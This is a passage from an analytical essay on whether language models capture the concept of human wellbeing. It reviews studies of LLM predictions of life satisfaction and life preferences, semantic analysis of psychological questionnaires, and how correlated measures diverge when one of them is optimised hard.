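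This bears on the third premise. Claude's predictions followed a real pattern in human lives, but Powdthavee suggests that the pattern can emerge from many individual predictions without the model representing it as a general fact. The regressions also reproduced much of the pattern, although a regression has no concept of inequality. Similarly, a model's predictions could follow the general factor in wellbeing without any one part of the model corresponding to wellbeing.

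An earlier study, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), found larger errors in four older models. It used the same survey, with 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a regression, which had the advantage of training on other people's ratings in that survey. Three of the four models gave far too much weight to education, and all four gave too little to people's sense of freedom.

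The models also missed most of the differences between countries. After the researchers accounted for income, health and other circumstances, real ratings ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, while the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of it. The models put Mexico, Colombia and Peru close to the United States or below it, although people there reported unusually high satisfaction. When the researchers told one model that satisfaction was generally lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its predictions for four African countries improved, but its predictions for Latin America also changed.

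These are clear errors in predicting people's reports, but some may not be errors about wellbeing. If Mexicans simply choose higher numbers than Americans with equally good lives, a model that gave both countries the same score would mispredict their answers even though it was right about their lives. Researchers cannot detect this by comparing the models only with people's answers.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models relied on similar wording instead of understanding. To test this, they gave the models fake research papers that linked listening to unicorn voices with high satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion with low satisfaction. Then they asked about people who did something in between, such as detecting whispers from fairy friends or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. In three of the four models, predicted satisfaction changed gradually from the unicorn end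 to the dinosaur end. The fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed no statistically clear effect.

The researchers conclude that the models treated similar language as if it meant the same thing. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the models had little information other than similarity. A person who believed the fake papers might also expect a pet dragon to be more like a dinosaur than like a unicorn's voice. The models' overestimate of the link between education and satisfaction is more worrying, because there is evidence about that link.

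Errors of this kind also appear within one country. *Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Simulating Regional Psychological Structures* reports a 2025 test in which DeepSeek simulated survey participants from different parts of China. Outgoing people tended to be happier among real participants but less happy among the simulated ones.

### Choosing between whole lives

Asking a model which of two lives is better comes closer to asking it about wellbeing. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,907 Americans to read pairs of life stories and choose which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story was a few paragraphs long and described work, family, friends, hobbies and death. The researchers randomly varied details, including income and age at death, and gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs.

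Two people who read the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's choices correlated with people's at 0.33, or 0.36 when it reasoned before answering, so they predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is probably mainly because the model gave something like the majority's answer with less noise. People's own choices were noisy, correlating at only 0.49 when they saw the same pair again four weeks later. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the life most people truly preferred in about 86% to 92% of pairs.

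GPT-5.4 was less accurate about how people trade one good against another. Relative to income, it valued a longer life about 45% more than people did when it answered directly, and more than twice as much as people did when it reasoned first. The order of the stories also affected its direct answers about five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Telling the model about each person's age, family and attitudes did not meaningfully improve its predictions, so it seems to have reproduced the typical American's preferences rather than those of particular people.

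A desire theorist might treat these choices as evidence about wellbeing, at least if the people choosing were well informed. A hedonist would ask how the people in the stories felt. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether the model's answers reflect what people really prefer or reproduce systematic human biases.

### Sorting questions by meaning

Other researchers use language models to compare the questionnaires themselves. The models turn each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers, and statements with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Researchers can then group the statements by meaning before anyone has answered them.

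In *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) trained a model to predict from text alone how people's answers would correlate. In a test with new questions, its predictions correlated at 0.59 with the real correlations between single questions and at 0.84 with those between whole scales. *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales* describes a 2026 method that shortens questionnaires based on what the questions mean. When applied to the Chinese version of EPOCH, a wellbeing questionnaire, the method largely preserved the correlations among its parts.

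Sorting scales by meaning could help psychologists find those that measure the same thing under different names, or different things under the same name. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* proposes placing all psychological concepts on one map of meanings, but such a map does not show where one concept ends and the next begins. According to *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026), Wulff and Mata compared 459 scales by meaning and got plausible results, but their cut-off for deciding which scales had misleading names was largely arbitrary. Anyone using this method to decide whether satisfaction and flourishing are one thing or two would also have to choose a cut-off.

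The method also handles opposites poorly. *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) compared the embeddings of 50 personality statements with answers from 874,434 people. Statements with more similar embeddings tended to get more similar answers, with a correlation of 0.46. But pairs of opposite statements about the same trait had an average similarity of 0.58, almost the same as the 0.57 for pairs about different traits, so similarity alone could not distinguish a statement's opposite from a statement about something else. This is a serious problem for measuring wellbeing, because a measure has to count misery against happiness.

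Yanitski and Westbury also describe a Japanese study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one group in people's answers but not in the wording of the questions. People who sleep badly often have physical complaints too. Answers to questionnaires therefore contain information about people that the wording does not.

### Why language models are not independent observers

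Language models learn from what people have written, including novels, obituaries, advice columns and psychology papers, so their agreement with people is not independent evidence. If most writers overestimate how much education improves people's lives, the models are likely to do so as well. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest this explanation for the error they found.

In the life-story study, GPT-5.4 made its choices before the researchers published any of the human results, so it could not have copied them. It could still have learned the opinions behind those results from other writing.

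Testing several models adds little evidence beyond testing one, because they learn from much the same text and so probably share many errors. For example, if the errors of the six models in Powdthavee's study correlate at 0.8, the six together provide only as much evidence as 1.2 independent models.

The success of sorting by meaning weakens the first premise. Yanitski and Westbury report research on workplace surveys in which how similar two questions were in meaning explained 47% to 79% of the variation in how closely their answers correlated. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) warns that similar wording can create correlations between scales that measure different things. Some of the agreement between wellbeing questionnaires may therefore come from the language their writers shared, in which case a model trained on that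 language will reproduce that agreement.

A similar doubt applies to claims that AI models are converging on one view of reality. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that they are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories describe it. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that researchers there re-examined evidence that more capable models have more similar internal representations, questioned what the similarity scores meant, and found a more complicated picture.

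In *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether goodness is a natural abstraction, the researcher davidad argues that recent models have grasped what it means to be good "rather than merely mirroring human values". Good behaviour by models trained on human writing cannot settle whether this is true, because we would also expect it from models that only mirror human values. The two kinds of model would behave differently only where human writing is mistaken or doesn't address the question.

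A better test would use a system that had learned about people from records of their movements, illnesses, spending and friendships, without reading anything about happiness. If researchers looked inside it and found one variable that combined these much as people do, that would be some evidence for a natural abstraction. The 2025 update of Wentworth's *The Plan* describes this kind of search, which looks inside neural networks to learn which natural abstractions exist in the world. Even this test would not be fully independent, because people decide what to record and how to spend their money.

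### Agreement at the extremes

A learner can have a concept of wellbeing without caring about it, just as a skilled torturer can. But suppose an AI system does care, and tries to give people as much wellbeing as possible by its own concept. A high correlation between its concept and ours would be much less reassuring at the extremes than in ordinary cases.

When two measures follow bell curves and scores are expressed in standard deviations above the average, a person's expected score on the second measure is their score on the first multiplied by the correlation. The table uses the correlation between pleasant feeling and life satisfaction (0.79) and the correlation between pleasant feeling and wealth, looks, sex and status (0.50).

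| People chosen by the first measure | First measure | Second measure, correlation 0.79 | Second measure, correlation 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, on average | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Top tenth, on average | 1.75 | 1.39 | 0.88 |
| Top scorer in a thousand | 3.24 | 2.56 | 1.62 |
| Top scorer in a million | 4.86 | 3.84 | 2.43 |

For the top half on the first measure, the gap between the two measures is at most 0.4 standard deviations. For the top scorer in a million, it is about 1.0 if the correlation is 0.79 and 2.4 if it is 0.50. About 7,500 people in the million would beat the top scorer's expected score on the second measure at a correlation of 0.50, and about 60 would at 0.79.

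The winner scores so high partly because of things that affect only the first measure. The person with the most pleasant feelings out of a million people probably has good health and close friends, which would also make her satisfied with her life. But many others have those too, so to score highest she probably also needs an exceptionally cheerful temperament, which may have less effect on how satisfied she is with her life.

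These figures assume that the relation between the measures is the same at the extremes as in the middle. Researchers can hardly check this with questionnaires, because someone who gives the highest answer to every question cannot score any higher.

Selection is still fairly safe because it only picks from lives that people already lead, so the top scorer on one measure is expected to be far above average on the other. Deliberate optimisation changes those lives, and can raise one measure in ways that were very rare in the data researchers used to calculate the correlation.

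Suppose a government wants to raise life satisfaction and has ten units of money to spend. Each unit spent on local clubs and classes raises both life satisfaction and eudaimonia by 0.2 standard deviations. Each unit spent on persuading people to expect less from life raises satisfaction by 0.3, but lowers eudaimonia by 0.1 because people attempt less. If the government looks only at satisfaction, it will spend everything on persuasion:

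change in satisfaction = 10 × 0.3 = +3

change in eudaimonia = 10 × (−0.1) = −1

Margolis and colleagues found a corrected correlation of 0.72 between these two measures. Someone who relied on this correlation would expect eudaimonia to rise by 0.72 × 3 = 2.16 standard deviations, but it falls by 1. Spending everything on clubs would have raised both measures by 2. If persuasion affects everyone equally, the correlation across people will still be 0.72 afterwards, so measuring it again would not reveal the fall in eudaimonia.

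The same thing happens with the altered photographs of apples. Natural photographs that the classifier labels as apples also look like apples to people. But searching all possible images for the highest apple score leads to images that are not natural photographs, and the reason for the agreement no longer applies to them.

Adding more measures helps, because the government would then need policies that do well on all of them. But a stronger optimiser with more options is more likely to find a policy that raises every measure while harming something missing from the list, such as harmony within families. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to represent wellbeing as many goods with trade-offs between them, and to let people decide what improvement means in their own lives. Letting people decide gives some protection against a missing measure, since they can refuse a change that makes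 their lives worse in a way nobody thought to measure. It protects them less if the change also alters what they want, as lowering their expectations would.
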